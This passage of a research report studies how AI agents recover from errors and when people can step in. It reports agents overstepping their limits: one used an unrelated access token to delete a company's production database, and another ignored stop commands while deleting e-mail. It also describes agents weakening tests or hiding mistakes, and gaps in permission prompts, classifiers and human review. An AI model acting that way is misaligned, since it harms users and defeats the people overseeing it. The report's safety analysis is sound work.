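The other well-documented incident happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the side of the founder, Crane. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent in the coding tool Cursor ran into a login problem in a test environment and decided to delete a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the production database with a single request, in nine seconds. The backups that Crane could see were on the same volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

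More than 30 hours after the deletion, the cloud provider, Railway, still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the data was apparently complete. Full recovery therefore took between 30 hours and about three days. If observation had stopped at 30 hours, the case would have been censored and would have looked like permanent loss.

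In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

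The data came back too late to prevent some of the harm. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. The three-month-old copy also lacked the accounts of newer customers, whom the outside payment system kept billing. When the full data returned, someone presumably had to combine it with what customers had entered over the weekend.

Other cases ended worse. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a Claude Opus 5 agent that destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. Public incidents are too few, and too selectively reported, for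 us to estimate a recovery rate.

### What a rollback probability depends on

A single rollback probability for an agent would mix very different actions. Suppose 80% of an agent's harmful mistakes are file edits, 15% are database changes and 5% are messages to outsiders, and the team can undo 95% of the file edits, 60% of the database changes and none of the messages. The overall rollback probability is 0.85. If the same agent moves to a job where the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, the probability falls to about 0.60, although every undo command works as well as before. The estimate has to be conditional on the type of action and on whether its effects have left the system.

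It also has to be conditional on a usable copy surviving the mistake. Since the February incident, Grigorev's system has restored a copy of the database every night and run a simple query on it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A year of such tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. But the tests start from an intact backup, so they don't measure how often a mistake destroys the backup too. If one destructive command in ten also deletes the backup, and 1% of the remaining restores fail, the probability of losing the data is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01$, or about 0.11.

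Who has the authority to make a repair affects both how likely it is to succeed and how long it takes. A restore that the team can run itself may take half an hour, while one that needs the cloud provider may take a day or more. If a database has to be back within eight hours, a backup that only the provider can access should get little credit in the risk model, even if the provider nearly always restores the database eventually.

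Finally, the probability depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. If a system waits 48 hours before deleting data permanently, a deletion that goes unnoticed for longer can't be undone this way. If the time to notice is exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 hours, as it might be for a busy database, only 2% of deletions go unnoticed that long. For an archive where the mean is a week, 75% do, so the same undo feature leaves a much larger never-recovered share.

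## AI agents correcting their own errors

An agent can recover from a mistake by restoring a checkpoint, but more often it keeps working and corrects the mistake with further actions. For example, it may click in the wrong box, see the text appear there, and then click in the right one. A risk model can include this self-correction as a recovery transition, but only if someone has measured how often it happens and how long it takes.

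In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured both. They collected 1,259 traces (step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results) and identified 1,403 errors in them. In 986 of the traces, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 operated a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In the other 273, an agent running on GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites.

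### Onset, recognition and recovery

Each error has up to three time labels. Onset is the step where the error first occurs. Recognition is the first step where the agent acknowledges the error or acts specifically to correct it. Recovery is the first step where the trace shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. In one trace, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8, five steps after onset.

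Of the 725 errors that agents recovered from, 172 have no recognition point. For example, an agent may switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product without mentioning the loop.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, first labelled the traces independently. Automatic rules and a further model review flagged doubtful labels, and three researchers then checked every label. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers went through the whole trace again and agreed on new labels. They could see the models' labels and explanations as they worked, which may have influenced them. The researchers may never have reviewed errors that both models missed. The agent probably missed many of those errors too, so the measured recovery rates may be too high.

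An error that comes back after the agent has fixed it counts as a new error, which also makes recovery look more common. An agent that breaks the same setting three times and fixes it twice counts as having recovered from two errors out of three, even though the setting ends up wrong.

### Differences between agents

Desktop agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors and the Web agent from 32.8%:

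| Agent | Errors | Recovered | Share | Errors per trace | Unrecovered errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| All desktop agents | 1,202 | 659 | 54.8% | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5, Web | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

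Sonnet 4.5 recovered from the largest share of its errors, but Kimi K2.5 had slightly fewer unrecovered errors per trace because it made fewer errors. A risk model should therefore include both the error rate and the recovery share.

The gap between desktop and Web is hard to interpret because the model, the tasks and the surrounding software all differ. The Web traces also contain no screenshots, so an error would count as unrecovered if its recovery was visible only on the page.

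In the fairer desktop comparison, the recovery shares on tasks where all three models made errors were 43.8% for Claude 3.7, 64.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi. But the models tended to recover on different tasks. Among the shared tasks where at least one model recovered from all its errors, all three did so on 7.8% and one did so on 52.9%. A recovery rate measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same tasks.

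### A nonrecovery curve in steps

When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks. The longest recoveries took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on Web tasks. Every desktop model had a median of two steps, so these models differed much more in how often they recovered than in how quickly.

A constant recovery rate per step doesn't fit these figures. With a median of two steps, the longest of the 600 desktop recoveries that Duan and colleagues could time should be about 20 steps, not 78. A lognormal with $\sigma = 1.2$ does much better. Its typical longest recovery is about 77 steps for the desktop sample and 48 for the 66 Web recoveries. With $p$ for the share of errors that recovered and $m$ for the median, the nonrecovery curve is

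$$S(t) = (1-p) + p\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{1.2}\right)\right].$$

| Steps since the error | Desktop | Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A median and one extreme value allow only a rough sketch of each curve, and the middle is less certain than the two ends. Both curves fall quickly at first, then level off at a high floor of 0.45 for desktop tasks and 0.67 for Web tasks.

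The floor matters much more than the slow recoveries. On the desktop curve, waiting 20 steps instead of 10 lowers the nonrecovery probability by only about 0.03, and 45% of errors would remain even if every recovery were instant. The chance that the agent will eventually fix an open error also falls quickly, from 0.55 at onset to 0.38 after two steps and 0.10 after ten.

### How the end of a trace affects the floor

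Duan and colleagues count an error as unrecovered if the trace ends before the agent fixes it. Some of these observations are censored, since the agent might have succeeded with a few more steps. Suppose that one desktop error in five happened too close to the end for the agent to fix it. Among the rest, the recovery share would be 0.548/0.8, or 0.69, and the floor would fall from 0.45 to 0.31.

The reason the trace ended also matters. An agent that reaches a step limit might have recovered later, so its error is an ordinary censored case. An agent that declares the task finished will take no further steps, so treating its error as censored would wrongly assume that it could still recover. Step limits can end a large share of runs. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) stopped agents after 15 tool calls, and 27% of trials ended at that limit.

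To properly estimate the share of errors an agent would never recover from, an analyst would need to know how many steps followed each unrecovered error and why the agent stopped. But if the deployed agent has the same step limit and stops for the same reasons, the observed floor is the right number to use, because it won't get extra steps either.

### Whether fixing the error saves the task

An agent can fix an error and still fail the task. Duan and colleagues compared task success across the 727 traces that contained errors:

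| Errors recovered in the trace | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

If the function that matters is completing the task, local recovery deserves only partial credit, since the agent still failed 40% of the tasks in which it fixed every error. Fixing only some errors seems to have been no better than fixing none. But the partial-recovery group probably includes harder tasks, because a trace must contain at least two errors to count as partial recovery, while a trace with no recovery may contain just one.

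The difference between 60% and roughly 20% doesn't show that recovery caused success, because agents may both recover and succeed more often on easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Agents fix all their errors in 85% of easy traces and 15% of hard ones, and they complete 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones whether or not they fix anything. The completion rate is then 61% among traces with full recovery and 19% among the rest, even though recovery has no effect. The real effect is surely not zero, since some errors make a task impossible until the agent fixes them. To measure it, researchers could copy the environment just after an error, remove the error from half of the copies and compare completion rates between the two halves.

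An agent can also complete a task without correcting its error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restored 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error and let up to 12 models continue from each one. In one of their three environments, which simulates personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests left the original error in place. In some, the agent never reversed a duplicate payment. An analyst who used task success as evidence of recovery would count these runs as recoveries.

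Dokme and colleagues define complete recovery much more strictly. The agent must undo the error, leave everything else intact and finish the task. In the environment with a simulated customer, it must also tell the customer about the error. Without help, the best model did all this in 16% of cases. The errors are also harder to correct than a misplaced click. Each one had left a wrong state behind, often after the software had reported success, and in most runs a different model had made the error.

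Dokme and colleagues also checked whether a fix existed. They demonstrated one in 57 of the 129 cases, proved from the software's code that none was possible in 15, and could not determine whether one existed in the other 57. The 15 impossible cases belong in the never-recovered share, however capable the agent. Where they could identify exactly when a fix became impossible, it was at the erroneous action itself, so the agent never had time to repair the error. No model repaired 12 of the 57 cases with a demonstrated fix, even with detailed repair guidance.

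### Recognition and correction

An agent can't correct an error it hasn't noticed, except by luck. Kraishan tested how often agents notice errors by adding faults to the tools that six models were using. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when the tool had worked correctly, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms.

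A general instruction to check each result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models Kraishan tried. Models may be especially poor at checking their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures how much less often a model corrects an error in its own output than the same error from another source. This shortfall was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average shortfall of 64.5% for fourteen open models and reports that adding the word "Wait" removes most of it. The models were evidently able to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

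Agents don't always recover from errors they notice. In Kraishan's trials, agents that noticed the fault recovered in 55.6% of cases, and agents that didn't recovered in 55.7%. Comparing these rates is a misleading way to judge whether noticing helps, because a wrong value often changed what the agent reported but not what it did, so the final state could be right even when the agent had missed the fault. Among faults of the same type, agents that noticed the fault recovered more often, but the link became weaker and statistically uncertain after Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

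Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run, but two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. The 59.6% recovery rate after a timeout should therefore be compared with 63.3%, not 100%.

Two other results show more clearly that recognising an error is different from correcting it. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), two agents using GPT 5.1 each recognised about 34% of errors in a graphical interface, but one completed far more tasks. In one of Dokme and colleagues' environments, telling models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, hardly changed how often they corrected it.

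Signs of failure can also appear too late for an agent to recover. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point when the run became unrecoverable, and about 16 for the first visible sign of failure. "Unrecoverable" means only that no successful correction was seen after that point, so some of these runs might still have been saved.

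### Recovery rates for other models

Small models recover much less often. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, on two sets of multi-step tasks. The model made errors in 84% of runs and later corrected 18.7% of its erroneous steps. It corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs with errors, and in 3.4% of those on the customer-service tasks.

Some of the difference from Duan and colleagues' rates arises because Li and Cai count each erroneous step, while Duan and colleagues count repeated failed attempts as one error. Suppose an agent fixes one mistake immediately and repeats another for nine steps but never fixes it. The recovery rate is 50% counted by error and 10% counted by step. Li and Cai also used a single model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as the judge and told it to be conservative, so it probably counted doubtful cases as uncorrected.

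Training Qwen3-8B with a standard reinforcement-learning method reduced the number of errors but left the recovery rates almost unchanged. Li and Cai's method, which trains the model on examples of recovery, raised the share of corrected steps by another 2.5 percentage points.

Stronger coding agents correct their own errors much more often. *LH-Bench* (2026) recorded 590 errors in 96 runs that turned visual designs into working code. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 71.1% of its errors, GPT-5.2 74.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.6%. The type of feedback mattered more than the model. Agents recovered from over 85% of errors that produced a structured message, such as a compiler error, but from only 17% of those with ambiguous signs of a configuration problem.

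*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) found a similar spread among nine models working with office software. Agents given the documentation recovered from 54.8% of errors in executing a command. Agents never recovered when they had left part of the task undone, presumably because nothing indicated that a step was missing.

An agent's measured recovery rate also depends on the software around the model. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave models the same error in different positions in the conversation. When a temporary failure only needed a retry and the error stayed in the tool's output, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Repeating the error in a new message with a sentence of advice raised task success on one benchmark by 10 to 14 percentage points for explicit errors. It made no measurable difference on a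 second benchmark, which also included silent faults.

| Measurement | What counts as recovery | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *LH-Bench*, three coding agents | Error corrected during the run | 64–74% |
| Duan and colleagues, desktop agents | Error or obstacle gone | 46–66% |
| Duan and colleagues, Web agent | Error or obstacle gone | 33% |
| Li and Cai, Qwen3-8B | Erroneous step later corrected | 19% |
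| Dokme and colleagues, best of 12 models | Error undone, task finished, customer told where there is one | 16% |

These numbers can't be averaged into a general self-correction rate, so an analyst would have to choose the measurement whose definition of recovery matches the harm in the risk model.

### Why better models may correct a smaller share of their errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors. Each model attempted 500 school mathematics problems and then tried to correct its wrong answers without hints. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems and corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29.1%.

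Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Weak models make many arithmetic slips, which a second look can catch. Most of a strong model's errors come instead from misunderstanding the problem, and it is likely to misunderstand it again.

A stronger model can correct a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one even if it is better at correcting every type of error. Suppose that on 100 problems a weak model makes 30 slips and 10 misunderstandings, and corrects 60% of the slips and 10% of the misunderstandings. It corrects 19 of its 40 errors, or 48%. A strong model makes 2 slips and 8 misunderstandings, and corrects 80% of the slips and 15% of the misunderstandings. On average it corrects 2.8 of its 10 errors, or 28%, but it ends with about 7 wrong answers, compared with the weak model's 21.

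The evidence for the paradox itself is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them, so the 95% interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35% and includes both of the other models' rates. The models are old, and they classified their own errors by type. Among Duan and colleagues' agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per trace as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from a larger share of them.

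A different experiment, in *AndroidFlux* (2026), does support the idea that agents have trouble with the errors they tend to make. Phone-operating agents continued from their own mistakes and from one another's. GUI-Owl-32B recovered from 41.2% of Gemini Flash 3.0's errors but only 10.0% of its own. Lower recovery from an agent's own errors was common but not universal, and the kinds of error also differed between agents.

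A correction rate also leaves out the damage from unnecessary corrections. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) treats these as two separate rates, because a second look can turn wrong answers right and right answers wrong. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, fixes a share $b$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,b - a\,h.$$

Reviewing its own answers improves a model's accuracy only if $b/h > a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy before review, $b$ is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and $h$ is the share of right answers it makes wrong. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) also derives this condition. At 90% accuracy, $b$ must be more than nine times $h$, so a model that fixes 30% of its wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong gains 3 percentage points but loses 4.5. At 60% accuracy, the same rates would give a net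 gain of 9 points. In *SIRIS* (2026), where models reviewed their own judgments about flawed simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 correct ones wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong. A risk model that includes self-correction may need a transition from "working" to "failed" to account for these false corrections.

### Predicting which errors will recover

One recovery probability for all errors is less useful than separate probabilities for the promising and unpromising ones. Duan and colleagues built a method called ReCoF to distinguish them at onset. It combines classifiers trained on past traces with the verdict of a language model that sees the task and up to five recent steps. On 238 errors from tasks it had not seen, it did better than simply predicting that every error would recover:

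| | Accuracy of always predicting recovery | Accuracy of ReCoF | Unrecovered errors that ReCoF flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 76.5% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.3% | 77.1% | 58.9% |

For Sonnet 4.5, these results imply a recovery probability of about 0.28 for an error that ReCoF flags and 0.81 for one it doesn't, compared with 0.63 for all errors in the test. A risk model could use the two values on separate branches. But ReCoF receives the step where the error happened, whereas a monitor in real use would have to find the error first.

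Recoveries within a trace are not independent. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the first recovery, or errors of that type may simply be easy to fix.

### Steps and minutes

A step is one turn of the agent, usually some reasoning followed by an action. It can take a second if the action is a click, or an hour if the action starts a long computation. Suppose a harmful error has a time window of five minutes. With 30-second steps, the agent has ten steps, and the desktop curve gives a nonrecovery probability of 0.50. With steps of two and a half minutes, it has two steps, and the probability is 0.73.

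Pysklo and colleagues end a run after 40 turns or eight minutes, whichever comes first, so an agent that averages more than 12 seconds a turn reaches the time limit first. Traces that record only step numbers aren't enough to determine which limit would apply in another setting.

Some windows depend on the number of steps, because the agent's own later actions cause the harm. An agent that keeps editing a file after a mistake may overwrite the last good copy on its fifth edit, however long each edit takes. Other windows close at a clock time, such as when a customer arrives to collect a car or a payment clears overnight. For those, an analyst would need timestamps for onset and recovery.

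### Errors an agent has reason to preserve

The errors in these studies are mostly ordinary mistakes. A wrong click or a bad file path blocks the task, so an agent trying to finish has a reason to fix it and usually gets a signal that something is wrong. These rates are weak evidence of how often agents correct errors when they lack that reason and signal.

An agent that has misread its instructions may see nothing to fix, because every check it runs relies on the same misreading. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. More steps won't help such an agent unless one of them brings in that evidence.

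Other errors help the agent reach its goal. If a coding agent weakens a test so that its program passes, undoing the change would make the task fail again. An agent that has broken a rule to finish faster, or hidden a mistake from its user, would also lose an advantage by reversing the error. It may recognise the problem and leave it alone, and its fixing 66% of its misplaced clicks is no evidence that it would correct these errors too. An analyst should give no self-correction credit for them unless tests with similar incentives show that the agent reverses them.

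Errors that an agent has reason to preserve can account for most of the risk even when they are a small share of its errors. Suppose that 95 of an agent's next 100 errors are ordinary. It fails to fix 45% of these, and 1% of the unfixed ones cause serious harm. The other 5 are errors it has reason to preserve. It fixes none of them, and half cause serious harm. The expected number of serious harms is $95 \times 0.45 \times 0.01 + 5 \times 0.5$, or about 2.9. If the agent learned to fix every ordinary error, the number would fall only to 2.5.

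## People stepping in while an agent runs

Recovery from an error that an agent has reason to preserve depends on someone else, usually the person using the agent. That person has to get through four stages:

- noticing that something may be wrong
- understanding what the agent has done or is about to do
- deciding to step in
- acting, by stopping the agent or refusing it permission

Each stage takes time and can fail. Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the probabilities of getting through each stage after succeeding at the one before, and let $T$ be the total time for someone who gets through all four. The probability of recovery within a window $w$ is then

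$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,\Pr(T \le w).$$

The first four factors determine the never-recovered share, and the last determines how fast the nonrecovery curve falls. Even deciding to intervene can take a while, because agents fix many of their own errors within a few steps and a user may reasonably wait to see if that happens. Someone also has to detect the error, and the monitoring of AI agents has known gaps.

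### The agent's speed and the time window

In a station blackout, the batteries usually set the time window, but after an agent makes a mistake, its own next actions often set it. Suppose harm follows the first visible sign of trouble by 30 seconds on average, and a user who is watching needs 15 seconds on average to stop the agent. With constant rates, the user is too late with probability $15/(15+30)$, or 0.33. A fast mode for one of Anthropic's models generates output 2.5 times faster, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). If everything the agent did sped up that much and the user still needed 15 seconds, the average window would shrink to 12 seconds and the probability would rise to 0.56.

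Some actions leave people no time to step in. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with a single request, and stopping the agent after it sent that request would not have helped.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 public incidents by how the interaction between people and AI systems broke down. One incident can count under several headings, including these:

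| What went wrong | Incidents | With a highly autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 152 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or take over, and failed | 42 | 17 |

When people run out of time to step in, the agent is almost always highly autonomous. The last row includes the case of a director of alignment at Meta who watched an agent start deleting her e-mail. It ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and it had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. These counts can't be used to estimate the probability of successful intervention, because incident databases seldom include cases where someone stopped an agent in time.

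### How often people interrupt

Anthropic measured how often users interrupted Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It counted interruptions by turn, which is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The more experienced users also more often let the agent run without asking permission, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

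Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, provide independent data from open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions. Their figures run to September 2026, and these are for Claude Code only:

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | 45 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Longest 0.1% of turns | over 45 minutes | over 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to 9% | 4.5% |
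| Turns in which the agent stops to ask for clarification | more than users interrupt | about 3% |

The two sources differ on whether the agent or the user is more likely to stop a run. The developers Baumann and colleagues studied are early adopters, so neither set of figures necessarily describes ordinary users.

Those developers also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. These objections come after the turn has ended, which is soon enough to change code that nobody has used yet but too late to stop an e-mail the agent has already sent.

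An interruption rate measures how often users step in, which can differ from the probability that a needed interruption happens in time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 turns contain an error that only the user can stop, and the user interrupts 90 turns. Those 90 could include all 10 bad turns or none of them. If the user interrupted at random, the chance of stopping any given error would be 9%. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

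A falling intervention rate is just as ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have had less to correct, or may have been watching less closely. To tell which, an analyst would have to identify the turns that needed an interruption and record when the first sign of trouble appeared, when the user acted and when the harm became unavoidable.

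Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% had a person involved in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

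Even with an irreversible share of only 0.8%, the risk adds up over a long task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the chance lower for most runs and higher for a few.

### Requests for permission

When an agent requests permission, it waits for an answer, so the user can take a minute to decide without losing the chance to prevent the harm. The remaining risk is that the user doesn't recognise a bad request.

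Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

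Many users never see permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved all actions in advance in 80 of these, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

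In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action, and the user sees routine approval requests again only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An analyst can't count human approval of each action as a safeguard in those sessions.

### Experiments on catching agents' errors

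Researchers running a controlled study know which actions were wrong, so they can measure things that usage data can't show. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

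People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven extra actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about 8 seconds on each request. The blocking rate may understate how many extra actions they noticed, since some participants may have welcomed the help. Most (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

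Errors inside finished work are harder to catch. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the required automatic checks could not detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

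| Stage reached | Defects | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 | 92% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds, so a charge followed by an equal refund left a balance. A test with a cancelled charge looked sensible but could not reveal this error.

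Confidence was a poor guide to success, since participants rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. The share fixed also ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so the 39% average applies to these particular defects and not to human review in general.

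### Drivers retaking control

Research on automated driving includes many measurements of how quickly people respond, which the agent studies mostly lack. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from an alert or a hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

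The standard deviation measures how much average times differ between conditions, not between drivers, so it can't be used directly in a nonrecovery curve. Times also vary between drivers within each condition, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds in the slowest one, where drivers had a 60-second countdown.

Comparisons within studies show what changes the average:

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
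|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
| Sound alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

It is uncertain how much alerts help. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times, a much larger effect than 0.58 seconds.

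Drivers take longer to recover when they have more time to respond, which violates the assumption that recovery time is independent of the time available. Recovery times from a test that gives drivers plenty of time would therefore make them look too slow for an emergency. The averages also make drivers look too fast, because they leave out the never-recovered share, the drivers who didn't respond.

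Nearly all the studies used simulators, and 486 of the 520 conditions included an alert, so the driver usually knew that something was wrong. The driver also had few possible responses and working controls. The user of an agent may get no alert, may have to work out which of fifty actions was the mistake and may find that the stop command has no effect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, tasks in which the participant caught the silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average. That is the time for the whole task rather than a response time, but it suggests that understanding an agent's work can take minutes where a driver needs seconds.

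The driving figures are therefore best treated as an optimistic bound for an attentive user with a clear alarm and a working stop button. We can infer little from them about a user who has stopped paying attention. Wang and colleagues describe a fatal Tesla crash in which the driver used the automated system for 37 minutes of the trip and, despite repeated warnings, had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

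### Whether human review adds an independent chance

The reason to count human review separately is that people know things the agent and its automatic checks don't. A user knows what the request meant, so an agent's misreading can be obvious to them even when every test passes. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support this. People fixed 39% of the 71 silent defects, all of which had passed the automatic checks.

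Anthropic's evidence for its automatic mode points the other way. In each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. Its published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

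The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the classifier missed. If their catches had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those. Adding a human reviewer would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%, compared with 9.5% if the catches had been independent. The commands that the classifier missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too.

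Anthropic ran this study itself to support a product change, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. Even so, the gap between 5% and 39% is too large to ignore when choosing a number. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had a list of requirements and time to test finished code, while Anthropic's testers saw a single command in the middle of other work. Human review seems to add more when reviewers have a specific question to investigate than when they only have to press a button.

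Habituation reduces that contribution over time. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A short test would overstate the protection late in a long session by a factor of about three. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a similar pattern after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after it, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this result is only suggestive.

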